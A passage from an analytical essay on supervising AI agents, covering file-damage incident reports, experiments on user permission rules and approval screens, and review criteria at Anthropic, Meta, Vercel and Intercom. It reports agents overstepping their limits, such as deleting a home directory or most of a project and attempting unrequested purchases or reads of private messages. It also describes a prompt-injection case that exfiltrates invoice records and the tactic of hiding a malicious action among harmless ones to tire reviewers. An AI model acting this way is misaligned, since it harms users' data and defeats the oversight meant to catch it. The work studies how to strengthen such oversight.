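No public inquiry has examined an AI agent's failures as thoroughly as these two examined the shuttle's. The closest substitute is a collection of short reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report software problems. The paper classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of a possible attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

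They then identified causes, and a report could have more than one. The model was a cause in 168 reports, for example because it deleted files that the user had asked it to rename. The software that runs the model's commands was a cause in 218, often because its safeguards were easy to bypass. User review was a cause in 105. In 80 of these, actions ran on auto-approve, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. These two figures total 111, so at least six reports involved both.

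Better review would not necessarily have prevented the harm in all 105 cases. Zhong and colleagues cite a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. Someone could read that prompt carefully and still approve it. The researchers also counted causes across all 290 reports, so the 80 with auto-approve may not all be cases of confirmed harm.

The counts also can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from. Auto-approve was a factor in about 28% of the reports. If 10% of all agent sessions ran on auto-approve, those sessions would have been about 3.4 times as likely as others to lead to a report. If 40% did, they would have been only a little over half as likely. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code put the share between about 20% and 40%, depending on the measure and the user's experience.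 That range includes the share, about 28%, at which both kinds of session would have been equally likely to lead to a report.

Even with the right number of sessions, the comparison would be unreliable. Users may turn on auto-approve mainly for sandboxes and unimportant projects, which would make it look safer than it is, or for long and ambitious tasks, which would make it look more dangerous. People are also more likely to post about losing a whole drive than about losing an afternoon's edits, and they don't report damage they never notice. In the reports that recorded the user's awareness, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but that figure is surely too high for agents' errors in general.

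A collection of failure reports includes only sessions in which something went wrong. The managers who studied O-ring damage before Challenger's launch had the same problem, because they looked only at flights with damage. NASA at least had records of its other flights, so the commission that investigated the accident could add them. A comparable study of agents would need logs of ordinary sessions with and without prompts, matched for the kind of task and the files the agent could access.

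The reports are better evidence of how bad an error can be. Of those that recorded whether users could recover their files, 40% described permanent loss of some or all data, and another 29% described recovery that took substantial effort. These shares probably overstate the severity of a typical error, but they show that permanent loss happens.

They also show that the harm can be out of proportion to the task. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. A user who puts "tidying up files" in her lowest tier because she expects any mistake to be trivial may be judging the task by what she asked for, but the possible loss depends on everything the agent can reach.

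The reports contain very little about changes in users' habits. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had loosened oversight of deletions, but did so to get one job done, and nothing in the published description suggests that a long run of successes came before the change.

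## Experiments on rules that users set in advance

Setting a rule in advance to restrict one's own later choices is called precommitment. For example, a user might decide in her first month that her agent may never delete customer records, before a run of successes makes her more trusting or an afternoon of prompts tires her. If the software enforces the rule, it blocks deletions however tired or trusting she is at the time. Precommitment should help people who expect to choose badly later, provided that they set sensible limits and keep to them.

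### Whether people keep to their own limits

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, tested precommitment by letting 51 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set binding deadlines for three papers. Each day of delay lowered the paper's grade by 1%, so choosing the last day of the course for all three papers carried the least risk of a penalty, but only 27% did so. Grades in this group averaged 85.7, compared with 88.8 in a section with fixed, evenly spaced deadlines. In a second experiment, 60 students proofread three texts for pay. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who set their own and then those with only a final deadline.

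These results suggest that people want limits but set them too loosely. However, the proofreading result did not replicate. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (2024) repeated the experiment with 120 people, and deadlines made almost no difference to errors found, lateness or pay. It also found oddities in the original data. People who find many errors in one text should tend to find many in the next, as they did in the replication, but the original data show little sign of this. The two experiments also differed in that fewer than half the people in the replication submitted all three texts, whereas everyone in the original did. The classroom result still stands, but it compares two whole sections of a course that may have differed in other ways.

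A trading experiment gives better evidence, and its conditions resemble different kinds of permission rule. Investors tend to hold on to assets that have lost value. In *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2016), 72 people traded six simulated assets. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising in every round, so one that had fallen a lot was probably a bad one to keep. Some participants could set price limits at which the computer would sell automatically. Others set the same kind of limits but only got a message when the price reached one, and then had to decide whether to sell. The rest had no limits.

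On average, participants with automatic selling took 25.2% of their opportunities to sell at a loss. Those with no limits took 5.9%, and those who received reminders took 5.0%. The reminder had no measurable benefit, even though it repeated the participant's own plan when it applied. Fischbacher and colleagues ran the reminder group in a separate session, so comparing it with the no-limits group is a little less reliable than comparing automatic selling with no limits.

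When a user sets a permission rule that blocks or allows an action, she makes the decision in advance, as she would with an automatic sale. A rule that makes the agent ask is more like a reminder, because she still has to decide later, when she may be tired or have just seen the agent succeed twenty times.

Even a rule that settles a decision works only until the user changes it. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) studied 187,521 traders at an online brokerage that required a loss limit for every position but let traders revise it. When a position was losing money, the traders' most common action was to change the limit to allow a larger loss. In a related experiment with gambles, 80.7% of the people who reached a limit they were free to ignore went on to take more risk. Yet people were as willing to start gambling with such limits as with binding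 ones, which Heimer and colleagues call an "illusion of commitment".

The comparison with AI agents is limited because these traders loosened their plans after losses. After gains, they tended to sell earlier than planned, which reduced their exposure. The trading studies show that people abandon their own rules under pressure, but not that a run of successes makes them loosen those rules.

### Three ways to supervise an assistant

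In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested rules that people wrote for an AI agent. In August 2026, Yan recruited American adults who did not work in the software industry and analyzed results from 113 of them. Yan had preregistered the study by publicly recording the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. These were attempts to call the airport, buy travel insurance, buy a lounge pass, delete an old work timesheet, post publicly about the trip, read the user's bank transactions, and read the user's private messages.

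One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Before the day began, the third group set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule let the assistant act automatically ("allow"), required it to ask first ("ask") or barred it from acting ("never"). Five necessary actions fell outside these categories, and the assistant took them without asking.

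| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 fewer of the seven actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review. All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them.

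The rules reduced the number of prompts. Users spent about half a minute writing them, and the rules saved about 45 seconds of decision-making, so the net saving was too small to distinguish from zero. Users who kept the same rules for a month would save more, because they would write them only once.

### What happened under each rule

The 35 rule writers made 140 rules and faced 245 attempts at overreach. Most of their rules postponed the decision:

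| Rule | Rules written | Overreach covered | Went through | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through. They approved 66.8% of the overreach actions that "ask" rules sent them, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed every action and 46.1% among those with automated review.

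That higher approval rate accounts for the whole gap in protection. If the rule writers had approved actions under "ask" as often as the people without rules did, about 81 of the 199 would have gone through instead of 133. The rule writers would then have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the 59.6% blocked by the people without rules, who decided on each action individually.

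The "never" rules blocked every action they covered, including some necessary ones. Ten of the 16 concerned private information, where every attempt in the simulation was overreach, so they blocked 20 unwanted actions and no necessary ones. The other six blocked 11 unwanted actions and 11 necessary ones. For example, a participant who banned all messages stopped the assistant from answering a dinner invitation. People who choose "ask" may therefore be avoiding the loss of necessary actions. Still, 23 of the 35 chose it for private information, where "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, though they could not have known that.

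Participants also departed from limits they had stated minutes earlier. Before the simulation, all of them said how an assistant should handle eight examples. The rule writers later received prompts for 56 overreach actions that matched an example they had answered with "never", and they approved 24. Yan notes that they may have reconsidered once they saw the details. An "ask" rule gave them a chance to do so that a "never" rule would not have.

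The online shop developer's rule for database migrations is also an "ask" rule. It requires only her approval, so she can approve each migration within seconds without breaking it. She could settle the decision in advance by blocking the agent from the live database and running each script herself. This would stop her from approving migrations by reflex, though she could still run a script without reading it. Rules that settle decisions in advance don't always protect users, since the broad allow-rules common in Claude Code users' settings let the agent act without asking.

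### How far to trust the result

After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited people only for the rule-writing group, which had fallen behind. This made the comparison between groups less clean, but it did not create the gap. Without these later recruits, the gap between the rule-writing group and people who approved each action is larger, at 25.0 points.

The imbalance that prompted the recruitment is more worrying. The initial sample contained 34 people who approved each action, 44 with automated review and only 16 who wrote rules. If people had been equally likely to be assigned to each group, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 samples. The software may have assigned more people to some groups, or more people may have quit when they had to write rules. If they quit, those who stayed could have been unusually agreeable, which might also make them readier to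 approve actions.

The evidence is weaker for the comparison with automated review than for the one with individual approval. After a strict correction for the number of tests, the comparison with automated review had a *p*-value of 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the comparison with individual approval remained significant at 0.009. Two preregistered predictions also failed. Rules did not reliably save time or match people's earlier preferences better than automated review did.

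The approval rates under "ask" are not a randomized comparison, because rule writers saw a prompt only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask". Someone who firmly opposed reading private messages could have chosen "never", and their refusals would then be missing from the "ask" figures. This sorting cannot explain the main result, which counts all seven overreach actions for every participant. In the rule-writing group, 60.4% of these actions went through, compared with 40.4% among people who decided whether to approve each action.

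Approving overreach was not always a mistake, since a participant might have thought about the $12 travel insurance and wanted it. Calling the airport to confirm a flight is fairly harmless, and 30 of the 34 people without rules approved it, as did all 31 rule writers who were asked. Excluding the call, the gap in approval rates is still wide, at 61% compared with 32%. The experiment measured what people approved, not how carefully they reviewed it, and no real money or messages were involved.

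The session averaged about 11 minutes, which is too short to test precommitment well. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire participants, and nobody had months of successes with the assistant. A rule that settles decisions in advance should be most useful to someone facing their five-hundredth prompt. The experiment also compared complete designs that differed in timing and in which actions they sent to participants, so it cannot isolate the effect of writing a rule.

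### Why writing rules might make people more lenient

Any explanation for the higher approval rate is conjecture, because Yan did not ask participants why they approved what they did. People who had written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the danger and assumed that anything still reaching them was probably acceptable, much as the gamblers overestimated limits they could ignore. The ratings don't support this, since rule writers felt no more in control than anyone else, but a single question about control might not detect such a feeling.

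Choosing "ask" might also change what a request means to the user. A person who chooses "ask" rather than "never" for spending has in a sense half agreed to some spending, which someone without rules has not. When the assistant then stops to ask about a lounge pass, it is following her instructions, and that may make the purchase seem more reasonable.

Three simpler explanations fit the data less well. Rule writers were not just more permissive from the start, because adjusting for their earlier preferences barely changed the difference from the automated-review group. They don't seem to have hurried, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for people who approved everything. (The second group had more easy prompts, so the times are only roughly comparable.) Overreach was also more common in rule writers' prompts, at 52% compared with 39% for people who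 approved everything, so the tendency to miss rare targets would predict the opposite result.

An experiment could test these ideas by having all participants write rules and then showing them the same prompts. Half would learn that the software was applying their rules, and the other half that it was not. If the first half approved more of the prompts, feeling protected would be a likely cause.

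### Showing the user what an action would complete

People who keep "ask" rules might decide better if the prompts included more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless to someone who doesn't know what came before. In their example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's restriction.

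The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. The simplest described the action briefly, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in a sentence or two, such as that an attachment came from the full invoice records. It did not indicate whether this broke the rules. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

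| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Instructions and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The instructions and the log appeared together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of reminding people of their own rule. Stating the combined effect lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

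Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Half of all requests were unsafe, which probably kept people alert. The statements on the fourth screen were all correct, but in a separate test, the software meant to produce them detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and was inconclusive on six. A reviewer who trusted the software could be misled when it missed a violation.

The fuller screen takes about 17 seconds longer than the brief one, or 50 cents of the developer's time at the rate used earlier. With the fuller screen, people refused about 76% of unsafe requests, up from 45%. If those figures held at her shop, the extra time would be worthwhile for migrations where an error costs $50,000, even if only one in 30,000 was faulty. For help pages, where an error costs $200, it would be worthwhile only if at least one in about 120 was faulty. She would do better to reserve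 the fuller screen for critical tasks, which would also help keep her from getting too used to it.

### Rules over weeks and months

Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues measured whether users' rules changed over weeks. Participants spent about 11 minutes in Yan's study and about 20 in Hossain and colleagues' study, and none had a chance to revise a rule after a long run of successes. The studies therefore don't show whether a user would keep "never" for deletions all year or change it to "ask" after a good month and to "allow" after another.

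The brokerage's records contain each trader's original limits, every later revision, and the gains or losses that preceded each one. Researchers could use similar records for agents to find out when users loosened a rule and whether the agent's work, or the harm an error could do, had changed enough to justify it. They would also need to plant errors among the prompts to identify users who keep a rule but stop reading the prompts it triggers.

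## Criteria enforced by software or by organisations

Most of the rules people wrote in Yan's study postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and the user could then approve the action in seconds. Software or an employer can make that decision instead of the user. How well this limits drift depends on what the criterion refers to, who can change it, and whether anyone records the exceptions.

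A criterion for review can depend on consequences, such as "a person reads every change to payment code", or on a track record, such as "stop reviewing after sixty clean results". Only the second kind reduces review as successes accumulate. A limit protects a tired user less if she can lift it alone than if she needs a colleague's agreement. A record of exceptions lets people find out later how often a rule was set aside, but it does not provide protection by itself, as NASA had documented its waivers before Challenger's last flight.

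Four systems now in use differ on these points. One is Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI model reviews actions in place of the user. The other three decide which finished code changes a company can merge without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system, RADAR. Vercel, a web hosting company, describes its system in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, and Intercom, which makes customer service software, describes its own in *AI is approving our pull requests*.

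| | Basis of the criterion | Who can change it | What the system records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Mostly consequences | Anthropic, users, and administrators, who can add blocks that users cannot lift | Blocked actions |
| RADAR | Predicted risk, track record and fixed exclusions | Organizations within Meta, for their own thresholds | Reviewers' and authors' actions on each change |
| Vercel | Consequences and size | The company, partly in response to engineers' reports | Each rating with its reasons, and reported mistakes |
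| Intercom | Size, scope and the results of AI checks | The company, though any engineer can ask for a human reviewer | Every AI approval, with comments and test results |

### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code first applies the user's standing rules, with some exceptions listed in Anthropic's documentation. The agent may then read files and edit those in its working directory without a further check. Everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier, the AI model that decides whether to block an action.

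Edits inside the project skip the classifier because users can inspect them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. The classifier's default list is also based mainly on what an action could do, so production migrations would stay on it even after thirty had succeeded. Other entries include production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

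But the list covers damage to files and systems, not to a business. At the online shop, a change to the refund logic is an ordinary edit in the working directory, so the classifier doesn't check whether the refunds are right. By default, the agent may also upload the change to the project's main branch. If the shop puts that branch live automatically, a faulty refund rule could reach customers before anyone has read it. Auto mode replaces permission prompts, but the developer still needs some form of code review.

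Most of the classifier's blocks are soft, so a user can lift one by asking for the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorize the agent to overwrite a branch's history, but an explicit request to overwrite it does. By the same logic, the block on migrations should lift if the developer tells the agent to run a particular migration on the production database. Because the block only stops migrations she didn't request, it would not protect her from a faulty script in one she did.

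A hard deny blocks an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending code, passwords or other private data to outside destinations. Anthropic says a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command herself. Leaving takes one keystroke, and she then gets an ordinary permission prompt. A hard deny therefore works like a "never" rule only while the user stays in auto mode, and is more like an "ask" rule if she is willing to leave it.

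Users can add their own hard denies, but they can also remove the built-in one by replacing the whole list. A developer's exception can override her organization's soft block. An organization that wants a firm limit has to put a blocking rule in its centrally managed settings, which Anthropic says users cannot override. The classifier ignores exceptions stored in a project's own folder so that downloaded code can't include its own permissions.

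Auto mode suspends allow-rules broad enough to let almost any command run, including the developer's rule for all Python programs. These rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Narrower allow-rules still apply in auto mode, and they can let a harmful command through if it includes an option the user did not foresee. A separate setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds some delay.

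If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for permission. Users cannot change those limits, but approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. They will have seen few prompts until then, which may help them pay attention. However, Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so users may learn to expect false alarms.

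Claude Code keeps a list of the actions it has blocked. A settings file shows which exceptions are in force, but not when or why somebody added them. This makes it easier to find out what the classifier blocked than how the user's criteria became looser.

### How well auto mode protects users

In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked about 89% of them regardless of session length. Of the 143 commands that the human testers caught, auto mode missed only six. Having the testers review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

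If the testers had caught the commands the classifier missed at their usual rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Those commands were apparently harder for people to catch too. A human check after a classifier may therefore add less than the person's usual catch rate suggests, although more attentive reviewers might have done better.

In March, Anthropic reported a smaller test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Auto mode caused few interruptions, blocking 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

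In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier let a dangerous action through, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent, sometimes the user's earlier approval of a similar action. A past approval can therefore weaken a criterion based on consequences even when software applies it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

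Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7. The agent took a harmful action scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual approval sessions.

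Those are shares of flagged sessions only, so serious harm would have been more common in auto mode overall if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and some may have kept manual approval for their most critical work, where any mistake would score higher. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

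The developer can follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes herself by writing an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. She would have to write it carefully, because the rule matches the text of a command. For example, a rule for commands that begin with `git push` misses the same command with an option between the two words.

### Track records and a moving threshold at Meta

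Meta built RADAR because its developers were producing code faster than their colleagues could review it. Over one year, changes per developer rose by 51%, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. RADAR has since reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them.

A change normally has to pass several checks. Some code is ineligible from the start, including open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause trouble, mainly a failure in the live service. A language model reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part of the change is of a safe type, such as removing unused code. The change then goes through automated validation.

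Meta expresses the limit on the risk score as a percentile. At the 5th percentile, which is the default for code written by people, only the safest 5% of changes qualify. Some parts of the company use the 20th percentile for most AI-generated changes and the 50th for AI procedures with a good record.

Adams and colleagues call these procedures runbooks, which are reusable prompts that each handle one kind of change, such as repairing a broken test. A runbook can merge changes without human review only if, over the past 60 days, it has had no production incidents, few reverts (changes that someone later undid), few rejections by people, and enough merged changes to judge it by. One incident disqualifies it, much as one rejected lot ends reduced inspection in a factory. Each runbook has its own record, so success at removing unused code doesn't count towards approval for a different kind of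 work. The 60-day window also excludes older results, which may come from an earlier model.

The score estimates how likely an incident is, but two changes with the same score could do very different amounts of damage. Meta accounts for potential damage mostly through the exclusions and a list of banned runbooks. A percentile is also a relative standard, so if agents began writing riskier code generally and Meta recalculated the ranking, the safest half would still qualify, even though it would be less safe than before. A limit on the predicted chance of an incident would avoid this problem.

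Meta moved the threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so the safest half of changes qualified instead of the safest quarter. RADAR's approval rate afterwards was 60.31%, but Adams and colleagues do not give the earlier rate or a statistical test of the change. They report that people reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and that RADAR's changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. They conclude from this that the relaxed threshold did not reduce safety.

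The figures cannot settle that question because they combine changes from before and after the threshold moved. If RADAR had reviewed 400,000 changes under the old threshold and 135,000 under the new one, with twice the incident rate, the combined rate would be only 25% above the old one. RADAR also selects changes that should be safe, so they would cause fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random and that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. A stronger test would send a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

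Even so, Meta can learn from a track record much more easily than the shop's developer, who would need centuries to collect enough clean migrations. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day. Meta should count only similar changes whose failures it would have noticed, but for common kinds of work there could still be many.

Each organization within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has effectively switched off the risk score for AI-generated changes and relies on the language model's review. Local control lets a team whose mistakes are easy to undo accept more risk, but it also lets the people who gain from faster merging decide how much review they need. Meta's review software keeps dated records of what people did with each change, so an investigator could trace a change that skipped review. But Adams and colleagues do not say when the threshold moved, or what incident rate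 would have made Meta move it back.

### Fixed high-risk areas at Vercel

Vercel sorts changes by what an error could damage. An AI model labels each pull request, and anything that affects authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure is high risk and needs human approval. Changes to documentation, styling or tests can merge without approval. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always high risk, and changes to some protected parts of the code always need human approval. Under these rules, changes to the shop's refund logic and its database migrations would go to a human reviewer, however good the agent's record was.

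The risk categories are firm, but the model does not always sort changes into them correctly. It labels 93% of data integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. The remaining 7% or 8% could merge unread unless they touch a protected part of the code.

Before the trial, Vercel set three conditions for ending it: a revert rate above 5.1% of pull requests (three times the usual 1.7%), more than 7.2 rollbacks a week (returns to an earlier version of the live site), and opposition from the team. The revert limit was loose. Unreviewed changes eventually made up 58% of the total, so an additional 6% or so of them would have had to be reverted to raise the overall rate from 1.7% to 5.1%, if nothing else changed. Vercel also judged the unreviewed changes against a stricter limit of 1%.

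None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review was reverted, and Vercel puts the upper bound on their revert rate at 0.6%. Of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, two were reverted. This is good evidence that low-risk changes rarely caused problems bad enough to require a revert, at least during the trial. It is weaker evidence that review made no difference, because engineers could ask for a review when they had doubts.

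The trial's only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had correctly labeled high risk and a person had reviewed and approved. Even when a criterion selects the right work for review, a poor review can let a problem through.

Vercel records the reasons for each label, and engineers can report a label they think is wrong. Staff check these reports and add confirmed mistakes to the model's tests. This process makes the criterion easier to correct than one a reviewer has never written down.

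Intercom's AI approves just over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. It refuses large or complex ones and checks for safety problems and errors in logic. Small changes are easier to check and undo, but some are critical, such as a one-line change to the refund logic.

Developers reverted none of the 100 or so pull requests in Intercom's pilot. The company also reports that developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them, and people may have kept the harder work. Intercom also defends setting a goal such as AI approval for more than half of pull requests, arguing that it prevents hurried human approvals. But a target for how much work skips human review gives a company a reason to relax its criteria regardless of the evidence about errors.

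### Whether criteria should stay fixed

The main case against fixed criteria is that models improve. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, argues in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that teams should keep re-evaluating where they need people, because the right balance between trust and checking will change with each model. A rule written for an unreliable agent can waste reviewers' time for years after the agent has improved.

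This argument is strongest for criteria based on reliability. A better model makes fewer errors, but each one can be just as harmful, or more so if people give the model access to more systems. Fung still wants human experts for some work, including areas with legal risk and security-sensitive code. An organization could keep a stable list of critical areas and base the amount of review for everything else on recent performance.

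A second objection is that people may disagree about which actions are risky, so a fixed rule imposes one person's tolerance for risk on everyone. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three reviewers labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and another only 45.

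However, a language model played all three reviewers, following instructions to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions. Turan had also chosen many of the actions because they were hard to classify. The kappa is therefore weak evidence of how often human reviewers disagree, or of how much disagreement there would be on routine work.

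If real reviewers do disagree this much, that is also a reason not to leave each decision to whoever is on duty, since a migration might get a careful reading one day and none the next. With a written criterion, a team can settle the standard once and apply it to everyone, including reviewers whose own standards have slipped over time.

### When asking people more often makes review worse

Turan argues that when an organization responds to uncertainty by sending everything to a person, more dangerous actions can get through, because harmless requests use up attention that the reviewer will need for dangerous ones.

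In Turan's simulation, software scores each action and either lets it run or sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* requests, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, this happens at the 65th request. Sending too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, while sending too many tires the reviewer, who is then more likely to approve dangerous ones.

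| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could hide a malicious action behind many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, when the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, a malicious action succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the software sent 26%, the malicious action never succeeded until about 100 harmless ones had come before it.

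The simulation assumes that people tire in this way, but Turan did not measure anyone's fatigue. The best settings also depend on the unusual set of actions, two-thirds of which Turan had labeled dangerous. Where dangerous actions are rare, the best share of actions to send for review would probably be much lower.

The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the riskiest requests catches 17% of the dangerous ones they see, and a reviewer who sees every request catches 10%. Sending every request would help only if the reviewer then saw at least 1.7 times as many dangerous ones. That isn't possible if the software already sends most of them.

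Vercel's trial provides some evidence from real work. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. The share of reviews of high-risk changes that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the share of high-risk changes that people approved with little or no scrutiny barely fell, from 12.4% to 11.9%. The lighter load may have helped reviewers who already read the code but not changed the habits of those who didn't. Reviewers may also have raised more security concerns because the high-risk label showed them what to look for.

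Checking work afterwards is another way to reduce the pressure. RADAR lets some changes written by people go live before a person reviews them. This removes the wait and suits changes that are easy to undo, but the review would come too late for a migration that deletes customer records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to assess an agent's actions while it works.

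### Checking the reviewers

Organizations can also test whether the people who receive the critical work still read it. The most direct method is to plant errors and count how many they catch. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure what share of planted flaws get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. It also proposes measuring how long people take to review and fix a problem, since a surge of warnings could slow them down.

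Planted errors have the best evidence of the measures considered here, though some of it concerns measuring what reviewers miss and some concerns improving detection. Anthropic's planted commands measured how much testers missed, but each tester saw only one, so the experiment could not show whether planting more would have kept them alert. Wolfe and colleagues found in laboratory searches that planted errors can improve detection. Vercel also plants attacks, but to test its AI model. It runs three kinds of prompt injection before every release of the system and requires a perfect score.

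A small number of planted errors is better for identifying a bad reviewer than for confirming a good one. If the shop's developer missed all five planted faulty migrations, she would clearly be reviewing badly. If she caught all ten out of ten, she could still be missing as many as 26% of faulty migrations. She also cannot plant the errors herself, because she would know where they were. A colleague or the software would have to plant them and make sure that none ran if she approved it.

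Auditing long approval runs takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret. A perfectly attentive user who had good reason to reject 3% of prompts would still approve 50 in a row about 22% of the time. A long run is therefore a reason to look closer, for example by having someone else reread a random sample of what the user approved. Vercel did a kind of audit before its trial and found that people had approved over half of pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. It responded by dropping the review requirement for low-risk changes. Vercel did not test whether auditing makes reviewers more careful.

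Rotating reviewers might help if people become used to one agent or one kind of request. If habituation explains the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found on GitHub, a new reviewer would be an improvement. But if the experienced reviewers had learned what to look for, rotation would lose that knowledge. None of the four companies reports testing rotation, and a developer who works alone cannot use it.

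RADAR already does one form of scheduled re-rating, since each runbook's eligibility depends on its record over the last 60 days. Vercel similarly checks its revert and rollback rates every week. Neither company compared this with leaving the tiers unchanged, and both measure mainly how often things go wrong. Re-rating criticality would mean estimating how much damage an error could do now, given the current number of customers, the state of the backups and everything the agent can access.

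Each re-rating is also a chance to loosen a rule. An organization can limit this by writing down beforehand what evidence would move a task to a lower tier, and by requiring approval from someone who doesn't benefit from faster work. Moves toward more review can be automatic, as when an incident disqualifies one of Meta's runbooks.
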